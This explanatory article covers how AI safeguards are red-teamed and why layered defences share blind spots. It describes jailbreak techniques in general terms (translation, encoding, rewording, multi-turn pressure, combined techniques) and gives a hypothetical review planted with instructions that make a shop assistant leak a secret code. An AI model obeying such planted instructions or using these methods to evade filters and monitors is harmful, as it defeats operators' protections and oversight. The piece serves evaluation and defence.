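# Testing AI safeguards in combination: rewording, long conversations and tool use

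## What are AI safeguards, and how are they usually tested?

AI safeguards are the measures developers use to stop an AI model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can help a student with chemistry homework might also help someone make a chemical weapon. Developers train models to refuse some requests, filter the text going in and coming out, restrict what a model can do with software tools, and monitor accounts for patterns of abuse. A commercial system usually has several of these layers of protection.

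Developers and outside evaluators test the layers by attacking them with permission, a practice called red teaming. The most common version sends the model one harmful request in a single message and checks whether it complies, often with the other layers switched off. This is a reasonable first test, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can also reword the question, translate it, keep talking after a refusal or have the model act through its tools, and can do several of these at once. Evaluators have begun to test for this too.

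### One request, several layers

Suppose an online shop runs a customer assistant on a commercial language model. The shop's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) contain a staff discount code and tell the model never to reveal it to customers. A careful engineer would keep the code out of the prompt. A customer then asks the assistant for the code.

The message first reaches an input filter, typically a smaller and cheaper model that only classifies text. Anthropic places such filters in front of its Claude Fable 5 model. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the kind of safety report developers publish with a new model, describes a two-tier arrangement. A fast classifier decides only whether a conversation touches on biological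 and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of threat a response falls into and blocks high-risk responses. A filter that reads only the incoming message can only estimate how harmful the answer would be, because no reply exists yet.

If the filter lets the message through, the next safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to recognise and decline prohibited requests. The model has more context than the input filter, since it works from the system prompt, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. However, it normally has no way to check a claim, such as a customer's statement that "I work on the tills".

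Newer systems add a check that runs while the model is still writing. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the model's internal numerical state rather than in its text. When a pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check confirms or dismisses the alarm.

An output filter then checks the finished reply. This is in one respect easier than checking the input, because the reply either contains the discount code or doesn't. But a filter that searches for the exact code will miss a reply that spells it out in words. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) cites encoded replies as a known weakness of output filtering and as a reason to combine filters with safeguards inside the model.

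The assistant may also be able to act, for example by looking up orders or issuing refunds. Tool permissions limit what it can do. If the shop caps automatic refunds at £50, the cap holds whatever a customer has persuaded the model to believe. But the cap can't distinguish a £40 refund to a fraudster from a £40 refund for a broken kettle. A softer safeguard is to have the model ask the user before it does anything consequential. This is a trained habit, not a hard limit like the refund cap, but the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, did well in OpenAI's tests of it, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on financial transactions and 0.93 on general confirmations.

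For its later GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI added a monitor for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the monitor reads the agent's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. Some requests also arrive without a persistent conversation identifier, and for these the monitor cannot join the separate steps into one history.

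Account monitoring covers the longest period of activity but is the slowest safeguard to respond. It can detect a customer who has asked for the code in thirty different ways over several days, even if no single request is alarming. The same requests are much harder to detect when they are spread across thirty accounts. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human review, and can then restrict or ban them. It calls this "a coarse tool".

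### Who is attacking: jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In the shop example, the customer who talks the assistant into revealing the code has jailbroken it.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, someone might post a kettle review containing a line that tells any AI system to add the staff code to its next answer. When another customer asks whether the kettle is noisy, the assistant reads the reviews and includes the code in its reply. An input filter that checks only the customer's message misses the attack, and account monitoring, if it flags anything, flags the innocent customer. A system with strong safeguards against misuse by its users can therefore still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the web pages and emails it reads.

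The meaning of "prompt injection" varies between sources. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) follows the security organisation OWASP in treating jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions a "direct" prompt injection and uses "indirect" for instructions planted in third-party content. Two published figures for prompt injection may therefore cover different attacks, so it helps to check what the evaluators measured before comparing them.

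### The standard test

The usual safety test has four parts: a fixed list of harmful requests, one message for each, a judge that marks every reply as harmful or not, and a percentage at the end. The judge is normally another language model, trained or instructed for the task. The percentage is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a given harmful behaviour y, as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

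where x₁ to x_N are the test messages, f(xᵢ) is the target model's reply to one of them, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. This version counts the share of attempts that succeed. Other studies count the share of harmful goals on which at least one attempt succeeded, which can give a much higher number for the same model.

HarmBench, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, is one of the most widely used of these tests. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 combining text with an image, and Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 automated attack methods against 33 models and defences. They built it because results from different papers were not comparable. Earlier work on automated red teaming had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, and the length set for the target model's reply, which nobody had standardised,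 could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They also tested judges on difficult cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful content, and found that many judges used in earlier work handled these cases badly.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a product rating. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe 24,000 prompts across 12 hazard categories. Half are for practice and half are kept secret for the official grading, so that developers cannot tune a model to the test. Several judge models jointly decide whether each reply breaks the rules. The top grade, Excellent, requires no more than 0.1% violating replies, or 12 across the 12,000 official prompts. The other grades are relative. A Good system produces between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference built from the two best-scoring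 small open models, so the grade depends as much on the state of the field at the time as on the system itself.

Such tests appeal largely because they take little human labour. A script can send thousands of single messages and collect the verdicts, whereas human marking of every reply, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, does not scale and is hard to repeat consistently. A fixed list also lets outsiders compare models, which they had long struggled to do. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues assembled five benchmarks and ran them on 24 prominent models. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and evaluators had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

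The developers of these tests mostly acknowledge what a single message leaves out. AILuminate's prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who asks outright and one who knows a little about safeguards and offers a misleading excuse. Neither revises the attack after seeing the reply, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who did would get "a substantially higher unsafe rate". MLCommons has since built a separate jailbreak benchmark that uses the same marking scheme and adds attack techniques. It reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

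Many published scores also cover only the model, without the safeguards around it. OpenAI runs its standard safety evaluations without the surrounding filters because a good filter could hide a badly behaved model, and it says in the Astra card that its jailbreak results cover one layer of the system. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of 15 commercial models, likewise tested the base models without content filters or the system prompts of finished products. The shop's owner can't tell from such scores how the whole assistant will behave, since it may be safer or less safe than the model alone.

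### Three ways to depart from it

Evaluators go beyond the standard test along three lines.

Reformulation means making the same request in different words, or in another language, format or context. For example, the customer asks in Welsh for the discount code, or asks for a short story in which a cashier reads it aloud. The secret is the same in each case, so a safeguard that blocks the plain question but allows the Welsh one is reacting to the wording.

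A conversation of several turns, each consisting of a message and its reply, lets the tester respond to what the model says. The customer might begin by asking about staff perks in general, learn that a code exists, and then ask increasingly specific questions about it. Some harms emerge only over several turns, and Ghosh and colleagues list these among the things AILuminate does not measure. Conley and Chang found that single-message and multi-turn tests ranked their 15 models differently, so multi-turn tests are not just a harder version of single-message ones. OpenAI now reports the two separately. Its static test for Astra uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts. In its multi-turn test, the attacker adapts to the model's replies and tries again, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every attempt the attacker is allowed.

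When an assistant can use tools, the evaluator has to check its actions as well as its final message. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to email a sample staff receipt. The assistant replies "Done, it's on its way", which any judge would mark as harmless, but the emailed receipt has the code printed on it. OpenAI therefore grades both actions and final messages in its tests for agents. Third-party text also reaches the model through tools, so most prompt injection tests need an agent of some kind.

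### Two senses of "combination"

A safeguard that holds in isolation can fail in combination, and the phrase covers two quite different situations.

An attacker can combine techniques. For example, a shop's AI assistant that is supposed to keep a discount code secret might refuse a request in Welsh and refuse to tell a story in which a cashier reads out the code, but reveal it when asked for the story in Welsh. The assistant would pass tests that tried each technique separately. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, designed a public ranking to test for this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how it broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in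 a domain. Under the same conditions for each model, the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show how much combining the techniques helped, because a single technique might have worked alone.

In the other situation, the developer combines safeguards and hopes that each will catch what the others miss. Luo and Han observe that earlier studies mostly tested defences one at a time. They tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, against 19 attacks. No single defence was always best, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Their experiments cover single messages typed by the user, so the result does not extend to long conversations or agents.

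OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much a second layer of safeguards can add. The company ran its best automatically discovered universal jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards in place at the time, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. Testing the model alone would have badly overstated the danger from that attack.

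OpenAI reports that on a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity cases, its monitoring caught 74.9% by checking the prompt, 79.8% by checking the model's output, and 80.6% overall. If "overall" counts cases flagged by either check, as seems likely from the numbers, adding the prompt check caught less than one percentage point more than the output check alone. If the two checks had missed cases independently of each other, together they would have caught about 95%.

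The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards, with more inside information than a real attacker would have. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

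## Why can safeguards that pass separately fail together?

OpenAI's two checks for GPT-5.6 together caught fewer cases than they would have if their misses were independent. Such a shortfall can have several causes. A safeguard may receive too little of an exchange to detect the harm. It may not have been trained on a kind of input that the model it protects handles well. Or it may miss the same cases as another safeguard, in which case it adds little even if it did well in its own test.

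### Each layer sees only part of the exchange

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant which discount codes are open to everyone, and the assistant correctly gives the summer code. The customer then writes "And the staff one?" and the assistant answers "Same as the summer one, but ending in 5." An input filter that checks only the latest message finds no obvious harm in its four words. An output filter that searches for the staff code finds nothing because the reply doesn't contain the full code, but the customer can work it out from the summer code.

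Both filters might have passed their own tests. An evaluator would normally test the input filter with plain requests for the code and the output filter with replies that contain it. Neither set of tests includes an exchange that is harmful only when its messages are read together. A filter that read the request and reply together would do better, though here it would also need the earlier turn. The model had the whole conversation, so keeping the code secret depended entirely on the model refusing.

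Filters also differ in which property of a text they measure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around two older open models. One filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, stopped every request that carried a gibberish string added by an automated attack, but none of the hundred requests that another attack had worked into fluent prose. It also missed the unaltered harmful requests, since they were ordinary English. Its score would therefore be either 100% or zero, depending on which test the evaluator ran. A classifier that reads the target model's internal state stopped 89% of the unaltered requests on Vicuna, the more easily jailbroken of the two models, but none of the fluent ones. Only a separate model trained to recognise harmful content did about equally well on all three kinds of input, blocking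 between 96% and 98%.

Some safeguards also change the text that later ones receive. In the CASCADE experiments, Luo and Han tested a standing reminder, attached to each request, that tells the model to answer responsibly. On its own, the reminder cut attack success by an average of 18.1%. A pair of output filters, or output guards, cut it by 83.7% with or without the reminder. But when placed between two input guards and three output guards, the reminder raised the cut from 95.9% to 97.4%. Its effect depended on the safeguards around it, which its separate score could not show. Luo and Han point out that a safeguard that modifies requests may change how an output guard behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that such interactions can also make a stack of safeguards refuse harmless requests that none of them refuses alone.

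### Safety training covers less than the model has learned

The model's refusals usually draw on more of the conversation than a filter sees, but they have their own weaknesses. The classic account of these is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

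Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can make them conflict, for instance by adding harmless-looking instructions about the style of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. Training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it tends to follow them. Once the reply has begun cooperatively, an abrupt refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text, so the model's earliest training favours continuing to comply.

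Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of these instructions mattered, not just their presence, by replacing them with neutral or opposite ones. The share of 32 harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6% for one technique and from 25% to zero for another. The researchers doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because the conflict is part of the training objective. Even during safety training, the method behind GPT-4 rewarded the model for staying close to its earlier behaviour.

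Mismatched generalisation means that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of the model's training. A model learns languages, formats and styles from an enormous body of text, while developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse. If nearly all of those examples are in English, the shop's assistant may understand a request in Welsh but fail to refuse it, even though it would refuse the same request in English.

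Wei and colleagues showed this with encoded text, which large models learn to read during general training but which safety training probably never included. One encoding technique worked on 34% of the requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of those to the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the smaller model couldn't interpret the text. The more capable model was less safe in this respect, and Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models learned to handle more kinds of input.

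A filter and a model can fail on the same message for different reasons. If the filter, usually the smaller model, can't decode a request, it won't flag it. The model behind it can decode the request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Wei and colleagues also combined techniques. On GPT-4, three techniques that worked on 22%, 25% and 34% of the requests when used alone worked on 56% when used together. The strongest combination, which added several more techniques, worked on 94% of the requests, and on 93% of a further 317 that they had not used in designing it.

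The rise from 34% to 56% does not quite prove that combining techniques works on requests where each technique fails alone. An attacker who tried the three techniques one after another would have succeeded on about 61% of the requests, if their successes were independent. The results for Claude v1.3 are better evidence. The same three techniques, used alone, worked on none, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, so they covered at most 17 between them. The combined attack worked on 21, including at least four requests where each technique had failed alone. That is a small number, but testing the techniques separately would have missed those requests.

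Wei and colleagues' two failure modes suggest why safeguards that pass separately can fail together. One technique can make a request less like the examples on which the model learned to refuse, and another can add pressure to comply where the model's tendency to refuse is weakest. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

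Developers have since trained their models against the best-known techniques of 2023. When Luo and Han gave attackers five attempts per harmful goal, fixed role-play characters worked on at most 1% of goals against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than the plain request did. One of Wei and colleagues' style instructions also did no better than the plain request, but another still worked on 38% of goals against GPT-4o, compared with 7% for the plain request. Attacks that disguise the request as part of another task worked much more often. With up to 36 attempts per goal, the most effective of them worked on 98% of goals against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for repeating the plain request.

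This is roughly the pattern one would expect if safety training blocks the forms of attack it includes and leaves others open. There was a hint of this in 2023, when Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play. It had apparently learned to recognise the role-play format as much as the harm.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for these failures are not well enough understood. Luo and Han left the strongest commercial models out of their main experiments because attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs. Those models have internal safeguards that outsiders can't switch off, so the low success rates don't show whether safety training itself has become broader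 or other layers are blocking the attacks.

### Safeguards can miss the same cases

Even safeguards with a good view and broad training may have the same blind spots. For two safeguards A and B facing the same attack,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses given that A missed)

Testing safeguards A and B separately doesn't measure how often B misses the attacks that A misses. If their mistakes are independent, this rate equals B's ordinary miss rate, so two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1%. If B fails wherever A fails, the pair misses 10%, the same as A alone.

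The argument for layering safeguards often assumes that they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which one safety technique fails one time in a hundred, and several techniques with independent failures all fail together one time in ten billion. Multiplying five failure rates of one in a hundred gives that figure. Much of the reassurance it offers depends on the failures being independent.

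Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the missing factor for checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that a check should block. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about 49% of the time, nearly five times its usual rate.

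One of those judges did much better when paired with hand-written rules that match patterns in the action's text. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. The rules don't use a language model, which may be why they and the judge made mistakes on different actions. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

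Yang's test detected no link between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but Yang doesn't claim that this establishes independence. Nobody adapted attacks to the checks in the test, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. On a set of cases from a field they were not written for, the rules missed 53%.

Software engineers examined the same assumption in the 1980s. For critical systems such as aircraft controls, some had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions run side by side, with the majority's answer accepted. Its promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from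 one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas the researchers' formula for independent failure implies about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Programs from different universities had faults in common, so shared teaching was not an obvious explanation. Some of these faults were simple oversights. For instance, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements.

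Knight and Leveson offered several possible causes. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Or ordinary testing may catch the mistakes few people make and miss the ones many people make. The second possibility should worry anyone who tunes several AI safeguards on the same public list of attacks. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one fairly small program, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Its supporters still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work.

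Programs written by AI seem to share failures too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents based on 23 models, which wrote 48 versions of the interceptor program. These versions also had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites a finding that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes using one strong model to check another less promising.

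A mathematical model had already shown that programs can fail together without any contact between the programmers. It comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program, picked at random from all those that programmers might have written, fails on input x. Two programs picked independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

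P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term is the joint failure rate expected if the safeguards failed independently. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the joint failure rate.

The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of plainly worded attacks and 50% of attacks in an unusual format, and a fifth of the test attacks use that format. Each filter then misses 10.8% of attacks overall. About 5.0% of attacks get past both filters, rather than the 1.2% found by multiplying the two overall rates, even though the filters' errors are independent within each kind of attack.

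### Working the CASCADE numbers

The results of Luo and Han show much the same thing in real safeguards. They tested four output guards against five representative attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They counted an attack as successful on a harmful goal if any attempt within its budget worked. Singly, the guards cut attack success by an average of 67.0%, 70.8%, 15.8% and 67.2%. Had they missed attacks independently, the fraction left would have been

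0.330 × 0.292 × 0.842 × 0.328 = 0.027

or 2.7% of the original attack success. In fact 12.4% remained, more than four times as much.

The results by attack show where most of the difference comes from. For each attack, the table gives the share of its original success that would have remained if the guards' misses had been independent, and the share that did remain. Both figures are averages over the two models.

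| Attack | Left if misses were independent | Actually left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text appended to the request, first method | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Text appended to the request, second method | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Instructions that discourage a refusal | under 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Request hidden among other tasks | 55.4% | 51.5% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the five | 12.6% | 12.4% |

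Multiplying the guards' miss rates separately for each attack, then averaging the results, gives a prediction that almost matches the measured average. A single attack, which hides the request among other tasks, made up 83% of what got past all four guards. On their own, three of the guards each stopped at most a tenth of this attack's otherwise successful attempts, and the fourth stopped well under half. The prediction of 2.7% was too low because it averaged this attack with attacks that are easier to stop before multiplying. Eckhardt and Lee's variance term corrects this mistake.

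The averages agree closely partly by luck, because the individual rows differ in both directions. With the second appended-text method, the guards missed the same harmful replies far more often than independence predicts. With the rewritten requests, they did better than predicted, probably because of how Luo and Han counted success. An attacker with 80 attempts can beat one guard on the fifth and another on the fiftieth, so both guards will look weak in separate tests, but beating them together requires a single reply that gets past both.

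The same calculation is much more accurate for safeguards at different stages. Luo and Han's most secure recommended combination uses two input guards, the reminder to answer responsibly and three output guards. Separately, the three stages cut attack success by 82.3%, 18.1% and 86.7%. If they failed independently, 1.9% would remain when they were combined, and 2.6% did. This fits the idea that safeguards which examine different things share fewer blind spots, although one comparison can't establish it.

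These sums are illustrative and do not measure how closely the safeguards' errors are linked. They rest on averages over five attacks and two old models, and a different mix of attacks would give different figures. Luo and Han also tested the three-stage combination on two newer small models. It stopped all five attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and four on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the attack that hides a request among other tasks still worked on 16.5% of goals, down from 99.5% without the safeguards.

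It remains unclear how much of the overlap comes from the safeguards and how much from the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The runs tended to succeed on the same requests, because the model complies more easily with some than with others. No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than two unprotected runs did. Controlling for how easily the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding the one strong classifier. On the more resistant Llama 2, it removed only 34%. Yang also found that no single share could be established for AI judges, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on how difficulty was measured. If the overlap comes largely from the requests, replacing one filter with a rival product may not remove it.

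### What layering is still worth

Attackers don't have to send an average mix of attacks. In the example of the two filters, an attacker who discovers the weak format can use only that format, and both filters will then miss 25% of the attacks instead of 5%. A stack of safeguards that stops standard attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to one designed for that stack. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, found that conventional attacks on a layered pipeline succeeded for 0% of a set of harmful requests, while an attack designed for the layers succeeded for 71%.

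Layering safeguards still makes attacks harder, and McKenzie and colleagues call it "a sound principle". Their conventional attacks failed, so an attacker had to develop something more specialised. Extra attempts also give account monitoring more to detect. Overlapping errors reduce the benefit of a second safeguard, but it still helps if it blocks something the first lets through. In Luo and Han's tests, the best single output guard left 29.2% of attack success and all four together left 12.4%. That is a large improvement, though much smaller than would be expected if the guards' errors were independent.

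Combining safeguards can also bring little benefit. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked assembled stacks directly, none of the four pairs they tried did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together, without the strong classifier, let attacks through on 57% of harmful requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six. The estimate from the separate tests was 47%, the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed. That was too low, even though it allowed for overlap between the safeguards. One likely reason is that automated attacks involve chance. If an attack on one safeguard happens to fail, the request is left out of the 47%, even though a new attack on the whole stack might succeed.

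Improving one safeguard doesn't guarantee that the combination improves. Yang added a package of rules about cloud computing to the hand-written rule layer, which reduced the layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. When the layer was used behind three AI judges, the added rules caught nothing new because the judges already caught those cases. The original rule layer, however, caught more of what three judges had missed than a fourth judge did, even though it had a higher miss rate on its own than most of the judges.

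## How much does rewording or translating a request change the outcome?

Yang's hand-written rules can miss a harmful action that is written in an unexpected way, and so can trained filters and models. Testers can check for this weakness by reformulating a request, such as by asking the shop's assistant for the staff code in Welsh.

The same kind of test works for harmless questions. In its AA-Symmetry test, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a model 120 questions in equivalent versions, for example with the answer options reordered or a yes/no question negated, and measures how far the model's probabilities stay the same. Evaluators testing safeguards also need to include harmless requests in the same forms as the harmful ones, because an assistant that refuses everything in every language is perfectly consistent.

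### What each form tests

A paraphrase changes only the words of a request. Instead of asking for the "staff discount code", the customer asks what the people behind the till type in to pay less. This mainly tests the input filter, which may have learned to recognise certain vocabulary, but the model itself can also be vulnerable. Luo and Han tested four methods in which another AI model writes the rewordings, with up to 80 attempts per harmful goal. Against GPT-4o, the methods worked on 34% to 87% of goals, compared with 11% for repeating the plain request. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only two of the four beat the plain request, which worked on 9%. Some of these methods also add persuasion or a new setting, so paraphrase alone probably explains only part of the effect.

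Putting a request for help in the past tense can make it look like a question about history. The customer asks how staff got their discount last year, and the answer is just as useful if the code hasn't changed. Most of the original words remain, so this tests the model's refusals more than a keyword filter. Developers may have trained the model mainly on people asking how to do something, not how others once did it. Changing the genre, for example by asking for a poem containing the code, also tests the output filter, which may recognise harmful information in plain instructions but not in verse. Literary rewriting still gets past many recent models.

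Translating a request tests the filter and the model separately, since one may know the language better than the other. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that two recent filter models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, reportedly cover 17 and 119 languages respectively. Much of the multilingual data used to build such filters is machine-translated English, so a filter may be listed as covering a language without having learned how its speakers phrase harmful requests. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also suggests testing dialects, messages that mix languages and words written in a different script.

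Testers use encoded text to check whether the filter can read everything the model can. In Luo and Han's experiments, one attack that obscures the request's text worked on 80% of goals against GPT-4o within 36 attempts, but on none against Claude Sonnet 4. The required answer format can also affect the result. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that in a test in 12 Indian languages, demanding answers in a fixed data format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

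If the customer photographs a handwritten note, a filter that reads only typed text cannot check it. The model then has to read the image and recognise that it should refuse the request. Few of the multilingual tests include images, but on the Korean benchmark KSAFE-MM, attacks succeeded more often when they used local material, especially in images.

Adding a professional or fictional context gives a reason for the request without changing what is requested. The customer might claim to be a manager checking the tills, or a novelist who needs a realistic detail. This tests the model's judgement more than the output filter, because the filter can look for the real code whatever reason the customer gives.

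A model can do well on one form of a request and badly on another. GPT-4o complied on almost all of Luo and Han's goals when an attack disguised the request as another task, but on none when an attack translated it. Averaging the two results would hide this difference. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish attack success rates separately for each family of techniques whenever they release a model.

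### Translation, from GPT-4 to recent models

Translation became a standard safety test after Yong, Menghini and Bach published *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the low-resource languages they tried. With high-resource languages, the share stayed below 15%. GPT-4 was less capable in the low-resource languages but could still give harmful answers in them. Attackers didn't need to speak the language because they could use public translation tools.

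Deng and colleagues (2024) found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user wasn't trying to get around the safeguards. Someone asking an ordinary question in a low-resource language could therefore get less protection than an English speaker.

Later models closed much of this gap, at least for known attacks. Against four older models, a published translation attack worked on 71% to 100% of Luo and Han's goals. On Llama 2, it worked on 71% of goals, compared with 9% for the plain request. But on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it worked on none of the goals within 36 attempts, which was worse than the plain English request. A general failure by the judge to recognise harmful answers is unlikely to explain this, because the same judge recorded many successes on the older models. The failure of one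 known attack doesn't show that these models are equally safe in every language.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes in an international network tested a wider range of harms. They gave the same requests to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with native speakers checking the translations. Human reviewers accepted answers that were both safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. The models did worst at resisting jailbreaks. For at least one of them, only about half of the answers to jailbreak attempts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages. The results are only indicative, because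 they come from single runs on models that were already old when the report appeared.

Overall, a model's safeguards can be weakest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% of the time in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models often followed the older pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

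The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, run at different settings for randomness. Grok accounted for 16 of the 22 and DeepSeek for another four. However, the researchers found a similar reversal on a second set of requests. They also checked whether Grok was refusing only because it had misunderstood the low-resource languages. Misunderstanding explained about 2% of its apparently safe answers, too few to remove the gap.

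A raw success rate can't show whether a failure came from the model, the request or the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty together. In their version, the probability that model j answers request i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

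The function σ turns the result into a probability. The first inner bracket is the model's resistance, made up of its general robustness (θ) and an adjustment for the language (δ). The second is the difficulty of handling the request safely, which is the sum of its difficulty in English (β), the language's general effect (γ) and any effect specific to this request in this language (τ). The factor α reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

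The part of the effect specific to a given request in a given language, τ, was large enough to matter. After allowing for the language's general effect, 44% of the requests examined were still harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons were more likely to show this extra difficulty than those about abstract harms such as discrimination. A model can therefore score well overall in Swahili while particular Swahili requests still get past its safeguards.

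### When the attack itself doesn't translate

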